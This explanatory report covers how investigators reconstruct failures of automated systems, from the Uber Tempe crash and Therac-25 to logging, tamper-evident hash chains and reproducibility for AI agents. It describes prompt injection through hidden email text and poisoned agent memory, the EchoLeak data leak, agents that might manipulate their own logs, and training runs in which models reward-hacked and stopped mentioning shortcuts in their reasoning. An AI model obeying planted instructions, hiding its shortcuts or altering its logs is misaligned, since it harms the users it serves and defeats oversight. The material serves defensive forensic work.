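The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was traveling at 44 miles an hour and was roughly 350 feet away. It first classified her as a vehicle, based on radar data, and later as an unknown object and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

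The system used these labels to predict where she would go. It combined the usual goal of an object with that label with the object's previous positions. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using the previous positions and started again.

| Label | Path the system would predict |
|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Along the lane, with the traffic |
| Unknown object | None; it treated the object as standing still |
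| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Possibly along the lane, with the traffic |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No set goal, but possibly across the road if earlier positions showed that movement |

Suppose a woman walks across the road at 4 feet a second and the system records her position every half second. After three readings she has moved from 0 to 2 to 4 feet, and the system can predict that in another five seconds she will be 20 feet further across, perhaps in the SUV's lane. If the system changes her label at the third reading, it erases the earlier positions and keeps only the 4-foot one, which doesn't show that she is moving sideways. It can build up a history again while the label stays the same, but another change erases that history too.

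WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system recognised a bicycle moving into the SUV's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. When it ended, only about 0.2 seconds remained, and the system was not designed to brake hard if it could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. Video showed that the operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

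The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip and had followed its rules, so error codes like Toyota's would have revealed nothing. A standard crash recorder might not have saved anything either, because a heavy vehicle barely slows when it hits a person. A 2,300-kilogram SUV that strikes a person and bicycle weighing 80 kilograms at 63 km/h loses about 2 km/h, short of the 8 km/h change that triggers recording, and the Volvo's air bags did not deploy.

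The investigators could trace the failed predictions to a written rule, which Uber later changed so that the system keeps an object's history when its label changes. The log was less useful for understanding the system's perception, because it recorded that the system had labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle but not why.

The reconstruction also depended on Uber's cooperation, since the company held the data and produced the playback. Some evidence about the operator came from other sources, including phone records showing she was streaming a television programme. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, Uber could not supply any documents showing whether or when it had checked its operators' phone use.

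### The Tesla data that the plaintiffs recovered

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the carmaker had a detailed record but told the plaintiffs it did not. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Tesla Model S was travelling at about 62 miles an hour. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

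The missing evidence was data and video from the seconds before the crash, which the car had sent to Tesla afterwards. Speed and pedal readings could show what McGee had done, but the plaintiffs also wanted to know what Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had detected. Tesla maintained it did not have the material. The plaintiffs then hired a forensic data expert, who recovered it and showed that Tesla had had it all along. Their lawyers accused the company of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

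Tesla's explanation may be true, since a large company can fail to find a file. But failing to find it by mistake would have harmed the plaintiffs as much as deliberately withholding it. They could not check Tesla's answer until their own expert found the data, and many injured people could not afford to hire an expert or would not know there was data to look for.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside, but in February 2026 she ruled that the evidence "more than supported" it.

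The jury also heard about Tesla's marketing, so the punitive award may not have been a penalty for the missing data. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer called the name "Autopilot" a sign that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment overturned. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages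 to three times the compensatory damages.

### What the recorder rule leaves out

The 20-second requirement will give investigators a longer record of measures such as speed, steering and braking, but not the kind of internal detail that explained the Tempe crash. Several commenters asked NHTSA to add data from driver-assistance systems. The agency replied that this was outside the scope of the rule, but that it might consider the idea later. Bosch, which makes equipment for reading recorders, recommended a separate device to record whether the driver or the automated system was in control. That would help in a case like the one in Katy, but the Tempe investigators already knew the system was driving and needed its labels and predicted paths.

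Part 563 specifies what a recorder must store and how accurate it must be, but it does not require the recorder to be independent of the computers whose faults its data may be needed to show. A carmaker could connect the recorder directly to its own sensor on the accelerator, so that a fault in the engine computer could not falsify the pedal reading. But the rule lets the reading come from the same sensor that the engine computer uses.

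Under federal law, the data in a recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and manufacturers must make a tool for reading it commercially available. An injured driver who still has the car can therefore get the data without the manufacturer's help. These protections cover the crash recorder but not the separate files that a car like McGee's sends to its manufacturer. Similarly, when an AI model runs on its developer's servers, the only detailed log may belong to the company that a plaintiff wants to sue.

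## What logs of an AI model or agent must contain

Uber's log of the Tempe crash was useful because it held the car's speed as well as the labels and predicted paths behind its decisions. Developers of AI agents also have to choose what to record before anything goes wrong. A good way to start is to list the explanations an investigator may later need to tell apart, then record whatever would differ between them.

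### One payment, four explanations

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email, supplier database and bank account. A clerk types, "Pay last week's invoices." The agent reads an email that seems to come from Northgate Paper, a regular supplier, with an invoice for £18,400 and a new account number, and sends the money to that account. Six weeks later, the real Northgate asks when it will be paid, and the company discovers that a fraudster forged the email.

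The bank statement confirms the payment but doesn't show why the agent made it. The email might have contained a prompt injection, which is a planted instruction, such as white text on a white background telling the agent that this sender needs no checks. A bug in the scaffolding might have dropped a warning that the account number had changed. The clerk's request might have been too vague. Or the model might have received clear instructions and the warning, and made the payment anyway.

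| Explanation | Records that separate it from the others | What investigators would find |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The raw email and the full text that reached the model | Hidden text addressed to the agent |
| Scaffolding bug | Each tool's result, and what the scaffolding passed on to the model | The database returned "account does not match", but the model never received it |
| Vague request | The clerk's exact words, the system prompt and the company's payment rules | Nobody had told the agent to check new account numbers |
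| Model error | All of the above, plus the model's outputs | A clear instruction and a visible warning, followed by a payment |

Investigators can find hidden text or a dropped warning directly, but they identify model error mostly by ruling out other causes. If the company kept the model's outputs but not the raw email, investigators can't rule out a planted instruction, and the model's developer will probably point that out.

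Several explanations can also be true at once. A planted instruction may work only because the scaffolding doesn't filter emails and the clerk set no limits. Whether the request was too vague or the model made an error is partly a matter of opinion, since the clerk could fairly say that any competent assistant would question a new account number.

In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw that researchers had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the attack, known as EchoLeak, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts do not establish why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for its user's wishes, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot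 received it, the prompts at each intermediate step, the outputs and the reasoning trace.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, are the agent's training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular job and include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent behaves given these factors. The researchers use the term "cognitive" to classify behaviour and do not assume that a model thinks as a person does.

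They divide cognitive errors into four kinds. The invoice agent could have made any of them, and each would need a different fix. It might have overlooked the new account number (observation), or noticed the change without connecting it to fraud (understanding). It might have recognized the risk but paid instead of asking the clerk (decision-making). Or it might have decided to use Northgate's old account and then entered the wrong number (action execution).

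The framework then matches causes to three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component;
- system documentation and access, including the exact version, the training methods, a log of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself;
- information about tools, such as their versions, what they allowed the agent to do, their errors and their state before and after the agent used them.

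Ezell and colleagues match some kinds of evidence to too few factors. They list user prompts as evidence about contextual factors only, but investigators also need the prompts to tell whether an agent misunderstood a request. They are right that investigators need records from each component. If the company logs only the agent's inputs and outputs, the logs will not include a warning that was lost inside the scaffolding.

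### The path to the payment

The cause of an incident may also occur long before the harm. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out how to report attacks on AI agents. They propose describing each incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and exchanges with other systems that led to it.

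Suppose the fraudster had emailed the agent in March to say that Northgate had changed banks, and the agent had saved the new account number in its long-term memory. In October a real Northgate invoice arrives, and the agent looks up the saved number and pays the fraudster. Every email from October is genuine and the clerk's request is clear, so investigators can explain the payment only if a log from March shows when the agent saved the number and which email it came from. A log that covers only October would miss the original error, just as a five-second crash recording misses a driver's first mistake if it starts too late.

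Pustozerova and colleagues therefore add reads and writes to memory to the records that Ezell and colleagues listed. They also want a record of delegation, because an agent may act for a person or for another agent. One agent might read the email and send a summary to a second agent, which makes the payment. The second agent never receives the hidden text, and both may work as their designers intended. To find the fault, investigators need the messages between the two agents. They also need a reliable order of events, since clocks on different machines can show different times. If the payment agent's clock is two seconds slow, the payment may appear to have gone out before the email arrived.

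The proposal distinguishes between what the designers allowed and what happened during the incident. For example, a company may have required a person to approve any payment over £10,000, but someone may have switched that rule off before the incident. An agent may have had access to ten tools and used two. Investigators need records of both what was allowed and what happened, because an agent exceeding its permissions is a different failure from an agent being given permissions that were too wide.

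Both frameworks rest on expert judgement and examples, not on trials in which investigators used the records to find known causes. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory. They wrote it for attacks, but say its description of the agent may also suit incidents in which the AI itself caused harm.

### The fields to record

For the invoice agent, the two frameworks together lead to a list like this.

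| Field | What the company should store |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the model and of the scaffolding, not just the product's name |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in force that Monday |
| Full context | Everything the model received at each step, including the raw email |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, the random seed and similar settings |
| Tool calls and results | Each lookup and payment order, with its exact contents, the response and any errors |
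| Memory state | What the agent had saved, when, and from which source |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to pay, and whose identity it used to do so |
| Human approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what was on their screen |

The sampling settings matter because a language model chooses its output partly at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each candidate. The temperature, T, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose, to simplify, that the agent's next token decides whether it pays the invoice or asks the clerk, and that the model gives these options probabilities of 10% and 90%. At a temperature of 1, the agent pays in 10% of runs. At 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.01 and 0.81, and rescaling makes the chance of paying 0.01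 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2%. Without the temperature setting, an investigator can't tell whether the payment was a fairly common result or a rare one. Investigators also need the sampling settings to replay the run.

Logs need to record what each tool call means as well as how it was carried out. If the agent works through the bank's website, its log might contain only a click at a point on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues call the difference between that record and "clicked the approve button" a semantic gap. The company can close the gap by storing the button's label, or an image of the page, with the click.

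Logs of human approval must also record what the approver was shown. An entry that reads "approved, 09:14" makes the clerk who approved a payment look responsible. But if the screen showed only "Northgate Paper, £18,400" and left out the change to the payee's bank account, the clerk could not have caught the fraud from it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also list the authentication tokens that an agent uses to log in to its tools. A log containing working credentials would be a target for theft, so storing an identifier for each credential would be safer than storing the credential itself.

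### Making later changes visible

Even a complete log is weak evidence if its owner could have rewritten it after the event. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

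The symbol ‖ means the computer joins the two pieces end to end before calculating the new fingerprint. Changing an old record therefore changes every later fingerprint.

A toy version shows the effect. A program starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each record, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. Someone then changes the second record from 480 to 408.

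| Original record | Fingerprint | Altered record | Fingerprint |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 480 | 320 | 408 | 248 |
| 75 | 315 | 75 | 811 |

An auditor who had written down the final fingerprint, 315, would know that something had changed. A forger could avoid detection in this toy example by also changing the last record from 75 to 579, which brings the final fingerprint back to 315. Designers of real hash functions try to make such substitutes practically impossible to find.

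The auditor's copy is essential because a company that holds the only copy of the chain can change a record, recalculate every fingerprint after it, and leave the chain looking intact. It can also delete the most recent records without breaking the chain. If the company sent the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, it could no longer alter anything up to that point without risking discovery. The outside party would learn nothing useful about the log's contents.

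A hash chain cannot expose an omission or a false entry made when the log was written. If the agent keeps its own log and follows a planted instruction to leave out the email, the chain will protect a log without the email. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs, and that attackers who know what a reporting scheme covers may design attacks it will miss. In the Horizon case, a chain could have exposed a later change to a branch record, but it would also have preserved all four copies of the £8,000 transfer that the subpostmaster had made only once.

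Companies can make omissions from the log less likely by using a separate program that the agent cannot control to record everything that passes between the model and its tools. They can also find omissions by comparing the log with records that other organisations hold. For example, a bank may have records of 12 payments by the agent on a day for which the agent's log has only 11.

### How far to trust the reasoning trace

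The reasoning trace is the closest of these records to an explanation in words. If the invoice agent wrote, "This sender is pre-approved, so I can skip the account check," and the email contained hidden text about pre-approval, together they are strong evidence of a planted instruction. Ezell and colleagues consider traces useful for all three groups of causes, since a trace may contain a false assumption or an explicit bad plan. But they caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

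A training accident at Google showed how a reasoning trace can become less informative. Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally penalized signs of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

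In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google removed the reasoning from view, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply to other models. The drop is consistent with earlier OpenAI research, cited by Ezell and colleagues, in which strong penalties on a model's reasoning led it to hide bad behaviour. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

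The more often models leave out shortcuts they took, the weaker a trace with no shortcut in it is as evidence that the model took none. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model did or did not take a shortcut, and assumes that models never mention shortcuts they haven't taken. If models leave out 11.2% of the shortcuts they take, then by Bayes' rule, finding none in the trace lowers the probability that this model took one from 50% to 0.112 ÷ 1.112, or about 10%. If they leave out 36.4%, the probability falls only to about 27%.

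An admission in a reasoning trace is therefore better evidence than the absence of one, though investigators still need to check it against the tool calls. They should also ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, since only the training records, not the incident log, might show this.

### Privacy, cost and deletion

The log that would explain the invoice payment also contains other people's emails, bank details and perhaps remarks about staff. EU privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and stored data can leak, so providers of AI models delete a lot of it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The fraud against the invoice company was discovered after 42 days, by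 which time a provider with the same default would have deleted its copy of the log.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not normally store prompts and outputs. This protects confidential material from a leak at the provider, but investigators lose a record that the customer could not have edited. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible without that record, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could at least reduce misuse.

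A customer can keep its own log even under zero data retention. The invoice company's scaffolding sends the prompts and receives the outputs, so it can store both. The log may still lack whatever the provider does not send back, such as the full reasoning trace or the results of the provider's internal filters.

How much storage a log needs depends heavily on its design. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to a context that the scaffolding sends to the model again in full. Storing the whole context at every step takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. Storing only the new tokens takes 100,000. At about four bytes a token, 10,000 such runs a day would fill roughly 102 gigabytes if the log stores the whole context each time, and 4 gigabytes if it stores only the new tokens. The smaller log must also record anything the scaffolding cut or summarised, or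 investigators cannot rebuild what the model received.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigating. They recommend a longer default period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using accounts that can make purchases. For incident reports, they suggest redacted logs. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate what a company stores from what it discloses, partly because an attacker might cause an incident to force a rival's secrets into a report.

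A company can delete a record without breaking a hash chain if it chains each record's fingerprint instead of the record itself. For example, it can later delete an email that contains personal data and keep the fingerprint. The chain still works, and anyone who has another copy of the email can check that it matches the fingerprint.

Courts can order a company to keep logs despite its deletion policy. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the outputs as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its duty to keep saving new data ended that September.

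The order covered a vast number of irrelevant conversations, but it could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted, and OpenAI said the order did not apply to customers with zero data retention. For a single incident like the invoice fraud, an early request to preserve one customer's logs would intrude on far fewer people and probably save more useful evidence.

### What American prosecutors will ask

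American prosecutors now have guidance on such choices. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced a memo for assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence"). A compliance programme is a company's system for preventing and detecting internal crime, and a good one can help persuade prosecutors to treat the company more leniently.

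*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche wants prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what an AI system did and of the part people played, including their instructions, decisions and any warnings. The DOJ memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also consider whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company that used zero data retention but stored its own logs would be in a much better position than one that stored nothing.

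In the invoice case the company is the victim, but suppose the £18,400 was a bribe and the invoice a cover for it. Prosecutors would need to know whether a manager told the agent to pay or the agent failed to question a false invoice. The memo leaves the elements of each crime unchanged, so if the offence requires intent, prosecutors would still have to prove that a person had it. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and handing the task to an agent does not protect the manager. The clerk's and manager's instructions may therefore matter more than anything the model wrote.

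Prosecutors are also to examine what the company allowed the agent to do and who was responsible for overseeing it. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memo's warning that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls work. An instruction in the system prompt to obey anti-bribery law would be weak evidence without records of whether the agent complied. Prosecutors may still credit a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem in time to fix and report it.

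The memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records, so a company that logs nothing faces practical consequences only if prosecutors later investigate. That risk may persuade a large bank that regularly deals with prosecutors to change its logging, but it gives a small firm that never expects to deal with them little reason to do so.

### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

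The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation using the system, generally for at least six months in both cases.

These duties have not started. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only pays a company's invoices probably belongs to neither group, so the Act may never require a log of the Northgate payment.

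The articles also leave most of the contents of a log to its designers. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the articles specify no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The six-month minimum can be too short. If the fraudster planted the false account number on 3 March, a company that keeps logs for exactly six months would delete the record of that entry in early September, weeks before the agent used the number. For agents with long-term memory, it would make more sense to keep the record of each memory entry while the agent can still use the entry, and for some months afterwards.

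Once the duties apply, a missing log could also count against a manufacturer in a civil case. According to the preamble to the EU's new product liability directive, a product that lacks legally required logging breaks a mandatory safety requirement, which is one of the grounds for presuming a defect. That could help someone like the woman whose insulin pump never recorded how much carbohydrate she had entered. But because the AI Act does not list the fields a log must contain, the manufacturer could reply that its pump kept a log and that the law did not require it to include her entry.

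## Reproducing a failure, from fixed programs to AI models

A log can show what a system did, but investigators often want to test their explanation by making the failure happen again. If they succeed, they know the suspected mechanism is real. If they can't reproduce it, their explanation may be wrong, or they may have left out a condition nobody realised was important.

### The Therac-25 and the speed of typing

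The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. It needed a much stronger electron beam to produce X-rays, and that beam was dangerous if it reached the patient directly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

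On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It indicated that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

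Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not produce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the steps with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the error appeared only when she edited quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software flaw could make it miss a correction entered during that time. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster,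 and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

The reproduction established how the overdoses happened, but not how large they were. Hager measured a dose of more than 4,000 rads, and AECL measured 25,000. Doses in other clinics' simulations also varied enormously, because the software set very different starting pulse rates from machine to machine.

After an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, AECL again failed to reproduce the error, but it found the probable cause by reading the code. The software added one to a counter each time it ran a setup routine, and it skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The overdose happened because the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. A tester who pressed it at random moments would have a 1 in 256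 chance of producing the error each time, and about a 32% chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts.

An explanation can also do harm when nobody has reproduced the failure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns later that year, staff trusted that claim and did not suspect an overdose. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

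The Toyota owners' experts never made a car accelerate on its own, and Barr's side had to kill software tasks deliberately to study the effects. The Therac-25 is a reason not to read too much into the failure to reproduce the acceleration. AECL's engineers had the right machine and the right software, but they still didn't trigger the fault because they typed too slowly.

### Ariane 501 and Qantas Flight 72

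Investigators had a much easier time with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

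Searchers found both guidance units around the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. They then ran the guidance software in a simulation with the actual flight's trajectory, which reproduced the failure. The source code was consistent with this account. The board considered the technical causes proven "beyond reasonable doubt".

The investigators were confident because the failure depended on the rocket's motion, which they had on record. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up only a fifth as fast. The board noted that a test of the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the problem, but nobody had run one before launch.

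Investigators of the Qantas Flight 72 accident had a good recording of the failure but never found what triggered it. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers and nine of its 12 crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains that one of three units supplying flight data had begun to send false readings, called spikes.

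The aircraft's flight computers compared the three units' readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. If the first or second unit's reading was far from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This protected the aircraft from most false readings, but not from several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The faulty unit had probably labeled one measurement as another, for example by reporting an altitude as an angle.

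The ATSB could not establish why the unit did this. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and radio interference, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have hit a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell. The unit worked normally after being switched off and on again.

Units of this type had shown the fault only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. At that rate, a laboratory running one unit continuously would wait an average of nearly 4,900 years to see it. One of the units that failed would have been more promising to test, but even it had shown the fault only twice.

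Airbus knew which pattern of spikes had got past the flight computers, so it fixed its part of the problem by redesigning how the computers handled the readings. Because the trigger was unknown, the maker of the data unit could not remove it and instead improved the unit's ability to detect such faults.

### Why a model can answer the same question differently

Random sampling can make a language model give different outputs for the same input. Investigators can remove this source of variation by reusing the original random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. But commercial models can give different answers even at a temperature of zero.

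The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230 and four 4s, which total exactly 1,246. If it starts with 1,230 and adds the 4s one at a time, each result rounds back to 1,230, so the final answer is 1,230. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16, and 1,230 plus 16 rounds to 1,250.

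- If it adds the 4s one at a time, it gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. The same thing happens with each of the other 4s, and the final answer is 1,230.
- If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16. Adding 1,230 gives 1,246, which it rounds to 1,250.

If this sum is the score for one candidate token and another scores 1,240, the order of the additions decides which token the model writes. Real computers keep more digits than this, so rounding usually matters only when two candidates are nearly tied. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input for every later one, so a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different answer.

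In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order changes. The AI company's researchers pointed out that a graphics chip (GPU) can repeat a large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. This was evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that thousands of calculations on the chip finish in an unpredictable order.

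The order of the additions depends mainly on how busy the server is. A server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch, because this is faster. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, often divide up their sums according to the size of the batch. One part of the chip may do a whole sum for one request when the batch is large, but when the batch is small, a kernel may split that sum between several parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle and combine their results at the end. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding.

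The server would therefore give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests from everyone at the same times, but a single customer cannot arrange that. Other customers' requests affect the result without appearing in that customer's log, much as the Therac-25's records did not show that the operator's typing speed mattered.

### A thousand runs at temperature zero

To measure the effect, the company's researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

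The researchers then replaced the kernels with versions that always add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. On a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard server. Thinking Machines Lab had not tried hard to optimise the fix.

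Other engineers soon adapted the method, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this cut the slowdown to about 34%. But a provider that turned the feature on for one customer would also slow down other customers' requests in the same batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut its output by 56%. The paper proposes making only selected requests repeatable, by checking their tokens and redoing any that do not match.

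The best recent result makes every request repeatable with much less slowdown than existing methods. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels already add numbers in a consistent order, but outputs can vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system holds constant the few settings that cause the switching, using values chosen in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard servers, while existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard ones.

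Xin and colleagues also tested how often ordinary variation changes the substance of an answer, by giving one model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server traffic. On a standard server, the wording changed for 790 problems, but the final answer changed for only 33, or 2.5%. Most variation may therefore be harmless, but an investigator cannot assume that it left a particular payment or medical dose unchanged.

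Randomly sampled answers can also be repeated exactly. With recorded seeds, the system reproduced all 512 test answers at a temperature of 1, even when the other requests in the batch changed.

Such a repeat works only with the same model, hardware arrangement and settings. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers can also change with the number and version of the GPUs, especially in models that write long reasoning before they answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses the case where an operator splits one model across a different number of GPUs. An investigator who moves a model from a provider's eight-GPU server to a laboratory's four-GPU server could get a different answer even if the weights and inputs were preserved exactly.

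### Checking what the provider ran

A provider might say that one version of its model produced an answer when it had used a cheaper one. Repeating the calculation is one way to check. In *DiFR* (2025), an auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares the tokens, allowing for small numerical differences. Because the seed is fixed, the provider can change very little of the text without being detected. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get only if its weights are public.

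For closed models, researchers are trying to replace the trusted copy with a mathematical proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats an exact proof as infeasible because of rounding, so it has the provider prove how far its results are from those of the model it claims to use. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of proving that an answer came from a model and hidden prompts that the provider had committed to in advance. An ordinary computer could check the proof, which would not reveal the weights.

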